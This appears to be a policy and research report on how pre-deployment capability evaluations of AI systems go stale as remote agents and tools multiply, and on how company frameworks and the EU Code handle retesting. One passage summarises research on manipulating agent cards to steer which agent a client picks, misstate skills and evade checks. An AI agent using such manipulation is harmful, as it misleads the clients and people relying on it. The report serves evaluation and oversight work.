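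The same model sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, for example by searching the web. Reasoning tools analyse it, as a calculator does. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Fourteen experts each classified 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. The model also used a US government database of occupations to match each tool to a kind of work. Software and other information technology accounted for 67% of the tools.

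The number of published tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Stein estimated use from the monthly download figures that the two main libraries distributing such software held for 3,854 of the servers. Action tools rose from 27% of this usage to 65% over the 16 months, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Among servers published by registered companies, the share of usage from action tools rose from 21% to 71%.

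AI systems also helped write a growing share of new servers. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. He counted only explicit traces, such as a coding agent named as co-author, so the true shares were probably higher. Part of the rise could reflect coding agents labelling their work more often. If agents can write most of a new tool, human effort limits the supply of tools less than it used to, and it may come to limit the supply of remote agents less too.

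Stein's monitoring was part of a collaboration between the institute and the Bank of England. He describes a trial with the UK's financial authorities, who wanted early signs of AI agents making payments, especially in cryptocurrencies, where regulators have less oversight and payments are harder to reverse. The number of servers able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein suggests that such counts can help regulators decide whom to interview and what usage data to examine. An evaluator could similarly track the kinds of agent relevant to a particular danger threshold, which would be more informative than the total number of agents.

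Public listings can also give some advance notice of tools that AI companies later build into their assistants. An unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a calendar tool into its assistant and eight months before OpenAI did.

None of these figures counts remote agents. A tool performs a particular function when an agent calls it, whereas a remote agent accepts a task and decides how to do it. The usage figures measure downloads, not calls, and a developer can install a server and never use it, or install it again on every new machine. The usage data also omit servers that run on their publisher's own computers, because these need no download, yet they are the servers that most resemble remote agents. Stein did not track what happened to each server after publication, so the total may include many that their developers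 have abandoned.

### How often organisations connect their agents

Organisations have been much slower to connect agents than developers have been to publish tools. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents, and found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely coordinate several agents by design. Most either gave agents to staff for work that a person or a program could check, such as coding and research, or let customers deal with a narrowly restricted agent, such as one that answers questions from a handbook.

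Exceptions included coding agents, which start their own helpers to work on parts of a job, and some customer-service systems, which pass a query from one agent to another. But Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents from different business functions through a protocol such as A2A.

The A2A project reports wider use, including production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. The two accounts are compatible because a company can use A2A entirely internally. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at the data company Eon describes using A2A to connect an assistant to three specialist agents Eon had built itself. Reid and colleagues also spoke to a limited selection of firms, and the A2A project has an interest in reporting adoption.

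Stein's results are also consistent with low adoption. Most of the tools he counted let one agent do more by itself, and an agent that can operate a browser has less need to hire another agent to use a website. With few customers, specialists have little reason to publish remote agents, which may help explain why the censuses found so few.

These findings are good evidence that a typical business user's agent won't delegate to unfamiliar agents today, but poor evidence about effective capability, which depends on what the system could do if somebody told it to try. One determined user with a payment card may be enough to get an agent to delegate this way. Reid and colleagues note that people who run consumer agents such as OpenClaw can approve a use themselves, without the risk and compliance checks that slow organisations down.

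### Why a listing is weak evidence of capability

An operator can claim any skill on its agent's card. *We Have All the Cards* describes ten ways to manipulate a card, in three groups: influencing which agent a client selects, misrepresenting what the agent can do, and evading checks. The researchers also built a system that inspects cards before a client uses them. With the best language model they tried as a judge, it caught 97.0% of the attacks they had planted in real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. Such a system could protect a client from many malicious cards, but a sincere operator with a poor agent can still write a normal card. The client would have to give the agent work to find out how good it is.

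Some registry entries do not correspond to working agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a system for registering agents on blockchains, and found that this was true of most registered identities. On Ethereum and Base, the main problem was that registrations lacked the address of a file describing the agent. On BSC, most files had the right format, but few listed any abilities. Counting such registrations would greatly overstate the number of available agents.

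Private directories cause the opposite error. Searching Google's Agent Registry requires a viewing permission, according to Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint*. A2A also lets an operator show a fuller card to clients that have logged in. So a customer's copy of the system may be able to reach agents that the developer cannot see. The developer can ask large customers which directories they have connected, or ask them to run the inventory from their own accounts. If neither is possible, the inventory should name the private directories it leaves out.

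The hardest changes to record are upgrades that operators don't announce. The card's version field can contain any text, and agentpeering, a small registry operator, points out that A2A does not require operators to announce major changes in an agent's skills. An operator can switch models, add a database or hire a human expert without editing the card. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the same test tasks and compare the answers. Because an agent's work can vary between attempts, one better answer is weak evidence of an upgrade, and each task needs several runs on each date.

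### What to record

The inventory should start with the directories the system can already search, including any its scaffold queries automatically. The evaluator can then add directories the system could find through an ordinary web search, and check for omissions using broad indexes such as APIs.io. Searches should use the same kind of account, location and budget as the deployed system, because these can change the results and the prices. Tools are also part of the environment, but listing them separately makes a few new agents easier to notice when there are many new tools.

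For each agent that could plausibly matter, a record might contain the following.

| Item | What to save | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, operator, address and every directory that lists it | Whether an apparent newcomer is an old agent in a new place |
| Search result | The query, date and position in the results | Whether the system would be likely to find it |
| Stated skills | The full card, before and after logging in | What the operator claims, and later edits to the claims |
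| Access conditions | Login method, identity checks, contracts and regional limits | Whether the system could use it without human help |
| Price | The advertised price and the actual cost of a test task | Whether it fits the budget |
| Version | The agent's version number and the protocol versions it supports | Whether the operator has announced a change |
| Response | The result of a simple request on several days | Whether it works at all |
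| Performance | Answers to a few fixed tasks, with scores | Whether it has the skill, and whether it later improves |

Saving the original files matters as much as filling in the table, because a later evaluator may want a field that nobody thought important at the time, and the operator may have replaced the card by then. The record should also include failed requests. If an agent was offline in March and working in April, the environment changed even though the directory listed the agent in both months.

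When an evaluation concerns a serious danger, such as biological weapons, sending part of the test to a stranger's agent could reveal hazardous information to its operator. A harmless task that needs the same skill is safer, but it leaves some uncertainty about how well the agent would do on the real task.

### Sampling from a long list

Testing every agent in a list of thousands would be expensive, and a random sample can easily miss the one that matters. Suppose a directory lists 2,441 agents, the number Onyx listed in July, and exactly one of them could do a step the system usually fails. An evaluator who tests 60 agents at random has about a 2.5% chance (60/2,441) of including that agent.

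A random sample is also weak evidence that useful agents are absent. Suppose none of the 60 sampled agents can do the step. If a share p of the directory could do it, the chance of finding none would be roughly (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than about 5% of the agents can do the step, but 5% of this directory is still about 120 agents.

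The search for strong agents should therefore start from the system's weaknesses. For each step that limits the system's success, the evaluator can write several queries, including some worded by the system, and collect the top results from each directory. The evaluator can then run a short trial to remove agents that don't answer or plainly lack the skill, and test the rest more fully. *AgentSearchBench* supports this approach, since even a few trial runs greatly improved its rankings. The trial should also include agents with unusual access, such as to a licensed database or a laboratory, even if they rank low, because their descriptions may match the query poorly.

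A smaller random sample is still useful for estimating what share of all agents in the directory answer, how many charge, and how often a claimed skill is real. The evaluator should keep this sample separate from the agents chosen for their promise, because those agents will make the directory look better than it is.

Comparing two directories can give a rough idea of how many agents both have missed. If one lists n₁ agents, the other lists n₂, and m appear in both, the total number is approximately

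N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

For example, if two directories list 400 and 300 agents, with 60 in both, the estimated total is about 2,000, although the directories list only 640 between them. The estimate assumes that being in one directory doesn't affect an agent's chance of being in the other. It will be too low if the directories copy from each other, because they will share too many entries, and too high if they specialise in different fields and share too few. The estimate excludes private agents that never appear in public directories.

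Once the first inventory exists, updating it takes less work. Software can repeat the saved queries, fetch the cards again and report additions, removals and edits, any of which might justify a new test of the system. A person needs to review only the changes that bear on the system's weak steps. Evaluators must also rerun the fixed tasks on the strongest agents whose cards have not changed, because an unannounced upgrade to one of them could matter more than many new listings. The inventory records only which agents were available to the system, so evaluators need its delegation logs to find out which agents it used.

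## Writing a pre-deployment result that shows when it has expired

The inventory of remote agents is useful to later readers only if the evaluation report shows how its conclusion depends on those agents. If the report states only that the system scored 16%, below the threshold of 50%, a reader six months later can't check whether the conclusion still holds. The report should also name the step that held the system back and estimate how good an outside agent would have to be at that step to bring the system over the threshold. Anyone who later finds such an agent will know that the conclusion no longer holds. Developers can also leave a safety margin, but it protects mainly against gradual growth, and a single agent that does the hard part of a task can raise the score by more than the margin at once.

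### What the report should state

The report should give the test dates, which may be weeks before publication. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each one describes Anthropic's models as of a stated "coverage date", at most 30 days before publication. A report on a system that can delegate should also point to the inventory saved on the test date.

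The budget includes money, time, computation and the number of attempts at each task. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, uses a measure called pass@10 in some cybersecurity tests, which is the probability that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. A system that succeeds on 16% of single attempts could score as high as 83% on this measure (1 − 0.84¹⁰). The score would be lower if the system kept failing the same tasks, but readers still need to know the number of attempts to interpret the 16%. The spending limit also matters, because a system that can spend $20 per task cannot use an agent that charges $30 until the agent's operator cuts the price.

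A system may have used no remote agents because the evaluators forbade it, because it found none worth hiring, or because it never looked. The report should also state the rules on delegation, including which agents the system could hire, whether a person had to approve payments, and whether remote agents could pass work on to others.

A reader also needs to know how hard the evaluators tried to get a good performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that reports can leave it unclear whether a low score reflects the model's limits or weak elicitation. In an October 2024 entry in its policy history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. For delegation, elicitation includes telling the system to seek help, showing it examples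 of good requests, and fixing simple faults that stop it from using the replies. The models in *DecisionBench* rarely delegated when left to themselves, so a low score means little without this effort.

Finally, the report should give the success rate for each step and the conditions under which its conclusion fails. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) recommends specifying which changes invalidate a claim, which signals would warn of those changes, and what evaluators must then retest. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system poses acceptable risk. It recommends that reviewers obtain a justification for how long a case will stay valid, and that the case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The reviewers were concerned because the developer was probably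 working to improve some of the capabilities whose absence the case relied on.

*R-BED* (2026) describes a register that could hold this information. Each record links a claim to the exact configuration tested, including the model, prompts, tools and permissions. It also contains the tested conditions, the date of the evidence, a review date and, optionally, a hard expiry date. Because each record lists the components the claim depends on, a small change may need only a note, while a larger one may require a person to confirm the evidence or evaluators to repeat the test. *R-BED* does not include remote agents among these components, so an evaluator would have to add them. The record should also describe useful agents that do not exist yet, because the arrival of one may be the change that matters most.

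### Three ways to allow for future agents

Evaluators can test the system with the best partners available now, simulate a stronger partner, or add a safety margin based on forecast growth.

Testing with current partners gives the most realistic result. The system has to find real agents, pay them and interpret what they return, so the score includes all the ways delegation goes wrong. In the invented three-step task, no agent available in January can do the third step, and the system scores 16%. Evaluators have to search the directories, run trials and pay fees, and they risk revealing hazardous tasks to strangers. The score leaves out anything that appears after the test date, as well as private agents the evaluators cannot reach.

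To simulate a stronger partner, the evaluators set up a mock remote agent that returns prepared, correct results for the limiting step, and they list it in a copy of the directory. The system still has to find this agent, send it a clear request and use the reply. Pasting the correct results into the system's instructions would be easier, but it would skip these stages, where delegation often fails. In *Lost in Delegation*, models garbled requests and sometimes rejected correct answers.

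The evaluators can also vary the mock agent's reliability. If the system finds and uses the agent nine times in ten, as before, it completes about 60% of the tasks when the agent gets the third step right 80% of the time, and about 75% when the agent is always right. If the system also uses the agent every time, it completes 81%.

The same arithmetic shows how good an agent must be to take the system to the threshold. If p is the agent's success rate on the third step, the system reaches 50% when

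0.9 × 0.9 × (0.9p + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.5,

which gives p ≈ 0.66. The evaluators can therefore tell later readers to look for an agent that completes the third step about two-thirds of the time. They can test individual agents for this without running the whole evaluation again.

Preparing the results takes the most effort in a simulation. The mock agent's wrong answers must also be plausible, or the system will detect them too easily. For a task related to biological weapons, experts would have to produce some of the information that the safeguards are meant to contain, so a harmless substitute may again be better.

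The accuracy of a simulation depends on how well evaluators anticipate what future help will look like. A new agent might take on the whole task or avoid the difficult step by using another method. Several modest agents might also help at once. If specialists raised the success rate on each of the first two steps from 90% to 99%, the third step would need to succeed only 51% of the time, rather than 62%, for the whole task to reach a 50% success rate. Simulation can also exaggerate the danger, because many systems will look dangerous when evaluators supply the dangerous part. Evaluators therefore have to judge whether an agent good enough to supply that part could plausibly appear before the next test.

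A safety margin is the easiest method to apply, because it needs a forecast but no additional tests. The developer bears most of the cost, since a wide margin may require expensive safeguards for a system that would never have reached the threshold. There is also little published evidence on which to base the forecast.

### A margin that looks safe

Suppose the evaluators give the system 200 tasks of this three-step kind, and it completes 32 of them, or 16%. They expect new agents and tools to add 2 percentage points a month, and they plan to test again in six months. The standard error of the score is

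√(0.16 × 0.84 / 200) = 0.026,

so a 95% interval extends about 5 points either way. Six months of growth adds 12 points, and the evaluators arrive at a cautious estimate of 16 + 5 + 12 = 33%.

| What happens over six months | Estimated score |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 16% |
| The score grows by 2 points a month | 28% |
| The same growth, with 5 points for sampling error | 33% |
| Twice that growth, with 5 points for sampling error | 45% |
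| One new agent does the third step correctly 80% of the time | 60% |

The estimate of 33% is 17 points below the 50% threshold, and adding another 10 points for weak elicitation would raise it to only 43%. The margin also covers a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two. This method is sound for gradual growth because a moderate forecast error produces a moderate error in the estimate, and the evaluators will probably see the score rising at the next test before it reaches 50%.

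The method fails in the last row because the gain comes all at once. An average of 2 points a month can come from steady growth, or from long periods without change and a 44-point jump about once every 22 months. If jumps occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within six months is about 24% (1 − e^(−6/22)). If a forecast gives only the average growth, readers can't tell whether a system is almost certain to stay below the threshold or has about a one-in-four chance of crossing it.

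A wider margin would not solve the problem. A system that always fails the third step scores zero, which leaves the widest possible margin, but the same new agent would raise its success rate on that step to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and its overall score to 58%. In *SkillsBench*, expert instructions had a similarly large effect on one task that the models had always failed without them.

The success rates on the other steps are more informative here than the total score. With a perfect third step, the system in the example would complete 81% of the tasks, but the second system described earlier, which has the same score and is equally weak at every step, would reach only 30%. No specialist in that step could lift the second system over the threshold, whereas many could lift the first. The evaluators of the first system might therefore write a result like this:

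> Between 11 and 15 January, the system completed 32 of 200 tasks (16%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 21%). It had one attempt, two hours and $20 per task, and could hire any agent in the two directories covered by the attached inventory. The evaluators told it to seek help. Its success rate was 90% on each of the first two steps and 20% on the third. With a simulated agent that did the third step correctly 80% of the time, it completed 60% of the tasks. The finding that the system is below the 50% threshold expires on 15 July. It expires earlier if an agent the system can reach completes the third step at least 50% of the time or the whole task at least 40% of the time, or if the system gets a larger budget or access to more directories.

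The limits of 50% and 40% are deliberately strict. An agent at either limit would take the system to about 38%, which leaves 12 points for errors in the tests and in the assumption that the system uses the agent nine times in ten. The evaluators still have a margin, but they apply it to the ability of a possible partner, so that they can get warning of a jump.

### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers both safety margins and expiry conditions. Developers of the most advanced models can follow this voluntary code to meet some of their obligations under the AI Act. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories compare each risk with criteria set in advance and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. Examples include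 "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and under-elicitation.

Measure 4.1 requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but doesn't specify its size or mention outside agents. A developer could read "capability improvements" to mean only changes to its own model. The chapter's opening principles favour a broader reading, because they say risk assessment should consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the system's architecture, the software others may integrate the model into, and the computing power available to it. An agent directory that the system can search arguably belongs in such an assessment.

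Measure 7.2 is better suited to jumps. In a report to the EU's AI Office, signatories explain why they consider the risks acceptable, give details of their safety margins, and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Evaluators who know that the third step limits the system can describe in the report an agent that could do that step, even though nobody can forecast the month in which one will appear. If one of the conditions later occurs, the signatory has grounds to update the report.

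How useful Measure 7.2 is therefore depends on how precisely developers write the conditions. Two evaluators could disagree about whether there had been "significant changes in the AI ecosystem." If the condition were instead that a reachable agent completes the third step half the time, they could settle the question by testing it.

Under Measure 7.3, signatories also report details that help a later reader judge the test: how they elicited the model, what resources the evaluators had, and what they assumed about the model's integration into AI systems. They supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If these samples include full transcripts, they can show whether the system looked for help and what it did with the replies.

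### How companies have treated foreseeable enhancements

Meta's policies concentrate on help that already exists. In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) committed to account for "tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that a particular threat actor might use to enhance a model. Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps the phrase but no longer ties it to a particular actor. It adds that Meta may explore risks that arise "in combination with other models, through task decomposition". This comes close to delegation, since a person or a system could divide a harmful task and give each part to a different model. However, "current" does not cover partners that appear after the test, and "may" does not commit Meta to exploring such combinations.

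Part of Meta's approach would adapt well to future agents. To judge some cyber risks, Meta identifies the steps that currently hold attackers back and tests whether its model can remove one of these bottlenecks. An evaluator could also test whether the model could complete the attack if another agent removed the bottleneck.

A developer might object that the danger in that case comes from the other agent, which an attacker could hire directly. The objection has some force when the client does little more than forward a request. It is weaker in the three-step example, where the attacker would still need someone to do the first two steps and combine the results. How much the objection matters also depends on how the threshold is worded. The test in version 1.1 of Meta's policy was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model that depended on a hired specialist, and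 that many others could replace, might not have qualified. The main test in version 2 is whether the model would "substantially contribute", and a model that finds the specialist and completes the rest of the work could meet it.

Anthropic looked further ahead under its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). It assessed whether a model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", which included scaffolding, fine-tuning and better prompting. "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or a large custom infrastructure. A public agent that anyone can hire for a few dollars would easily meet that definition, although the policy did not mention remote agents.

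The word "surprising" makes this assessment hard to prove wrong, because a developer can call any large gain a surprise after it happens. The 2025 policy reduced this problem somewhat by requiring informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next full round of testing. But Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that estimating future effects was "very difficult" given the state of research. The company undertook to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not make the case that the model was far enough below it. That rule is cautious for a system whose simulated score is over the threshold, but it could impose strict safeguards long before a suitable partner exists.

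Anthropic had already found it hard to justify the size of a margin. Its 2023 policy relied on a safety buffer in case a deployed model was more capable than tests had shown. According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company expected that the buffer would usually spare it from withdrawing the model. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the required "6x scaling buffer", because its techniques could not predict this confidently. It judged the risk to be minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly as models grew. That reasoning does not extend to remote agents, because one new listing can suddenly add a large capability.

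The 2026 policy relies more on frequent reporting. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must include its evidence about capabilities, its safeguards and its plans for further monitoring, but it need not state the conditions under which its analysis would fail. Readers can tell when the company assessed its models, but they may have to work out for themselves which new agents would change the assessment.

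*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, and they note that better scaffolding can change the threats even if the model stays the same. A margin helps only with unexpected gains that are small enough to fit inside it.

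### Does a result lose value with age?

A developer without a list of specific conditions might simply trust a result less as it gets older. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, offer a formula for this. They define Conf(D | E) as the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the evidence E is sufficient to justify a decision D, such as keeping a system in use. The decision is justified while this confidence exceeds a threshold τ, which should be higher when a mistake would do more harm. If nobody renews the evidence, they suggest that confidence falls approximately as

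Conf(D | E(t)) ≈ Conf₀ × e^(−λ(t − t₀)),

where Conf₀ is the confidence at the time of the test, t₀, and λ is the rate of decay. Confidence reaches the threshold after a time of ln(Conf₀/τ)/λ. For example, if it starts at 0.95, halves every 12 months and must stay above 0.80, the developer needs new evidence after about three months.

Srivastava and Sah present the formula as an illustration and do not derive it. They note that real decay is often discontinuous, and suggest that a more faithful model would let λ respond to signals from the environment. They advise basing the interval between assessments on a measured rate of decay instead of a customary date. This is sensible where the rate has been measured, but nobody has yet measured it for systems that hire remote agents.

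The formula also leaves out most of what an evaluator knows. It gives the same result whether the system was 5 or 34 points below the threshold, and whether the limiting step needs a common skill or a rare one. It doesn't use the inventory either. If a search in March finds no new agent that can do the third step, confidence in the January result should stay high. If the search finds one that does the step 80% of the time, confidence that the system is still below the threshold should fall almost to zero that day.

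Srivastava and Sah state that confidence should eventually return to the level it would have with no evidence, Conf(D | ∅), but their exponential formula falls to zero. The two agree only if a decision-maker without evidence would have no confidence in the decision. *Position* (2026), a paper on why evaluation scores expire, avoids this problem by giving each result a period of validity, after which its reliability drops to a floor that means "uncertain, not disproved". *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that age in days alone does not justify a general penalty. A dated result remains evidence about the system that evaluators tested, so the January score still measures what the system could do with January's agents, though inferences from it to later months become weaker.

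An exponential curve is reasonable here for describing the chance that something has happened unnoticed. Suppose that agents capable of doing the third step appear at random, on average once every 22 months, and nobody checks the directories. The probability that none has appeared after t months is e^(−t/22), which is 76% after six months. To keep it above 90%, the evaluators would have to check again within about ten weeks. A thorough search that finds no such agent largely restores the original confidence without repeating the full evaluation.

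Assuming a constant rate is probably too optimistic, because useful agents may appear more often each year if AI systems help write them, as they already help write tools. Searches also miss private agents and unannounced upgrades, so confidence would still decline somewhat between full tests. The six-month expiry date in the invented result is therefore reasonable only if somebody searches the directories several times before July. The date limits how long the developer can rely on the result if those searches miss something.

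## What company policies and laws require after deployment

In the invented January result, the evaluators named the kind of new agent that would make their finding expire early. The rules that apply to the system's developer determine whether anyone must retest the system when such an agent appears. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a new test, but only once the developer learns of the agent, and developers can dispute whether a new directory entry changes anything about their model. Under their own policies, Anthropic and OpenAI would most likely consider the agent at a periodic review, if at all. The laws of California, New York and Illinois mainly create duties when a developer releases or modifies a model, on set dates, or after something has gone wrong.

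### Triggers in the EU Code

The European Commission's code provides for two levels of testing. Under Measure 1.2, signatories run light tests at trigger points they choose. These tests can be automated and need not meet the standards of rigour for full evaluations. The code suggests defining trigger points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute (the computation a model uses while it works) or affordances. Depending on the results, the signatory looks more closely or carries out a full assessment.

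A developer could therefore commit to a light test whenever a directory lists an agent that seems able to do a step the developer's own system usually fails. It could also leave affordances out of its trigger points, because the list only gives examples. A new agent would never set off a trigger based on training compute alone, since a finished model uses no more training compute. But signatories have to justify their trigger points in the safety framework they give to the EU's AI Office, so the office could object if none of them covers anything outside the model.

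Measure 7.6 is stricter. A signatory must update its Model Report, the document that justifies releasing the model, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". Four of the code's five examples of such grounds could apply to a new remote agent.

The clearest case is when a condition the signatory listed in advance under Measure 7.2 has been met, such as a reachable agent completing the third step half the time.

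A developer that listed no such condition would have to rely on vaguer grounds. One is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities (its behavioural tendencies) or affordances, for example through "access to additional tools". Another is a material change in how people use the model or build it into AI systems. This second ground would cover a large customer connecting the model to a private directory, but it fits less well when a stranger adds an entry to a directory the model could already search.

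The most useful of the vaguer grounds concerns developments that "materially undermine the external validity" of earlier evaluations. The code's glossary defines external validity as how well test results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Signatories can demonstrate it by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. If evaluators tested the system with the agents available in January, and by March the system can hire an agent that does the hardest step, the real environment now differs from the test in a way that affects the result, even if the model hasn't changed.

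When any of these grounds applies, Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment, though the signatory can reuse any parts of the old one that are still appropriate. In the three-step example, the success rates for the first two steps might still hold, so evaluators could concentrate on the third step and on how well the system delegates it. The work would still take time, because the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

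The deadline depends on who caused the change. A developer that adds an agent directory to a model's tools must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model on the market. If someone else lists a new agent, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem, and the system can stay in use meanwhile unless the developer restricts it. Some difference between the deadlines is unavoidable, because nobody can test a real agent before it exists. But a developer that had simulated a stronger partner agent before release would already know roughly how serious the change was.

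### Does a new listing change a model's affordances?

The meaning of "affordances" matters most for a separate duty in Measure 7.6, which requires signatories to give the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed" since the last one. The sensible reading is that all three must be unchanged, though someone could claim that "and/or" requires only one to be.

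The code's glossary does not define "affordances." Appendix 1.3.3 lists them together with other sources of risk. The list includes "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" and, separately, interactions with other AI systems, so the code covers remote agents. It is unclear whether a model that could already search a directory gains new access when an entry is added to the directory.

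On a narrow reading, an affordance is a permission or a connection. The developer gave the model access to the directory before release, and since then only the directory's contents have changed, much as the web changes every day for a model with a browser. The examples in Measure 7.6 support this reading, because developers or customers normally provide further training, additional tools and more inference compute. The narrow reading also keeps the exemption usable, since hardly any model connected to the internet could qualify if every new website or agent changed its affordances.

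On a broad reading, a model's affordances include the particular agents it can use. A model could not have used an agent in January that did not exist yet, even if it had unrestricted access to the directory. The appendix counts other AI systems as tools, so a newly reachable agent is an additional tool in the ordinary sense. This reading also fits Sharkey and colleagues' definition of affordances, which includes opportunities for acting.

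The code's rule of interpretation also supports the broad reading. Signatories agree to read its terms in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and in a way that keeps the code effective as AI develops. The narrow reading would favor less cautious developers, because a company that gave its model access to all future outside agents at the start would never change the model's affordances again, while a company that approved each agent separately would change them with every approval.

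The broad reading therefore seems better for an agent that lets a model do something dangerous it could not do before, and the narrow one for the many directory entries that make no difference. The rule for immediate updates makes roughly this distinction with the word "materially". The six-monthly exemption omits that word, so on the broad reading almost any model with access to an open directory would lose the exemption. This is tolerable because the developer could reuse whatever still held from the last assessment and would do the extra work only twice a year.

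A developer has to know something about what outside agents can do to tell which ones matter, so it must do some testing before it knows whether further testing is required. A short trial of the few most relevant agents would usually be enough to decide, without a full evaluation of the developer's own system.

If a full evaluation follows, it must include delegation if people will use the model that way. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to test the model as it is expected to be used, with equivalent scaffolding or tool access, and to elicit its capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. So a developer could not renew its justification by repeating January's test with the directory switched off.

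### Models that escape the six-monthly update

The six-monthly duty covers only a signatory's most capable models on the market, so it leaves out some of the models that outside agents could improve most. In *DecisionBench*, the weaker models had the most to gain from handing work to stronger partners. The general duty to update when a model's justification fails still applies to smaller or older models, but their developers have no six-monthly deadline to prompt a check.

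A signatory can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month. The older model may stay on sale afterwards but no longer count among the signatory's most capable models. A signatory that releases models often could therefore go a long time without a scheduled update on a model that many customers still use.

The last exemption is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For most current models, the reference must be one whose risks the developer has already assessed in full and found acceptable. Under Appendix 2.2, the new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. There must also be no foreseeable new risk scenario. Finally, there must be no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk,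 though this list of differences does not include affordances.

Equal scores are weak evidence of equal risk when both models can hire help, as with the two invented systems that each scored 16%. If the reference model were the system that was equally weak at every step, the other system could pass the benchmark comparison even though a new agent could raise its score far more. A general clause denies the exemption if there are other reasonable grounds to believe the risk is materially higher, but the developer would probably need each step's success rate to recognise those grounds.

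A new agent might also make the reference model itself unsafe. If it does, the developer has up to six months to find another reference for the models that depended on it, or to treat them as subject to the whole code.

### Who has to notice

These duties are of little use if nobody knows about the new agent. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor their models after release, and the code lists market analysis, such as studying the capabilities of other models on sale, as one way to gather information for a risk assessment. But the code does not specifically require anyone to search agent directories, so a developer that never searches them may honestly have no grounds for an update.

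The AI Office may not notice new agents either. When the code came out in 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that nobody at the office was responsible for tracking developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended a foresight unit with strong technical staff. Without something like it, the office will depend mainly on what developers report, and developers can report only the agents their staff have found.

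### Anthropic's move from test triggers to Risk Reports

Anthropic's older policies would probably have led to a new test eventually, because elapsed time was one of their triggers. The first policy, from September 2023, set a three-month interval between evaluations. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished its latest round three days late, having used the extra time to improve elicitation. It also lengthened the interval to six months. According to Anthropic's summary of past changes, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Requiring a full evaluation every time a promising agent appears could cause the same problem.

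Under the March 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic first made a quick assessment of new and existing models as needed to see whether any was "notably more capable" than the last model it had tested in full. A model met this standard if its results on automated tests had improved as much as they would from a fourfold increase in "effective compute," which combines training computation with improvements in algorithms. A model also met the standard once six months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated, including better prompting and scaffolding. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no way to measure those improvements more precisely.

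The first trigger would miss a new remote agent unless the automated tests allowed the model to hire it. The second would have required a full test of an unchanged model after six months, ideally completed within about another month. Evaluators then had to consider the resources a realistic attacker would have, which could include the new agent. The executive in charge of the policy could also order a full test sooner. Google DeepMind took a similar approach in its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024 and since replaced. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

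Anthropic dropped these triggers when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, from July, relies instead on Risk Reports, published every three to six months, which cover all of the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Later reports therefore continue to cover an unchanged model for as long as the public can use it. This is an advantage over the EU Code, which focuses on the most capable models.

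The reports must include evidence about capabilities and any other considerations "material to our risk analysis". A new agent that could raise a model above a danger threshold is such a consideration. But the policy does not explicitly require new tests for every report. Anthropic could cite an old result for an unchanged model, and the staff who wrote the report would decide whether to check for new agents first.

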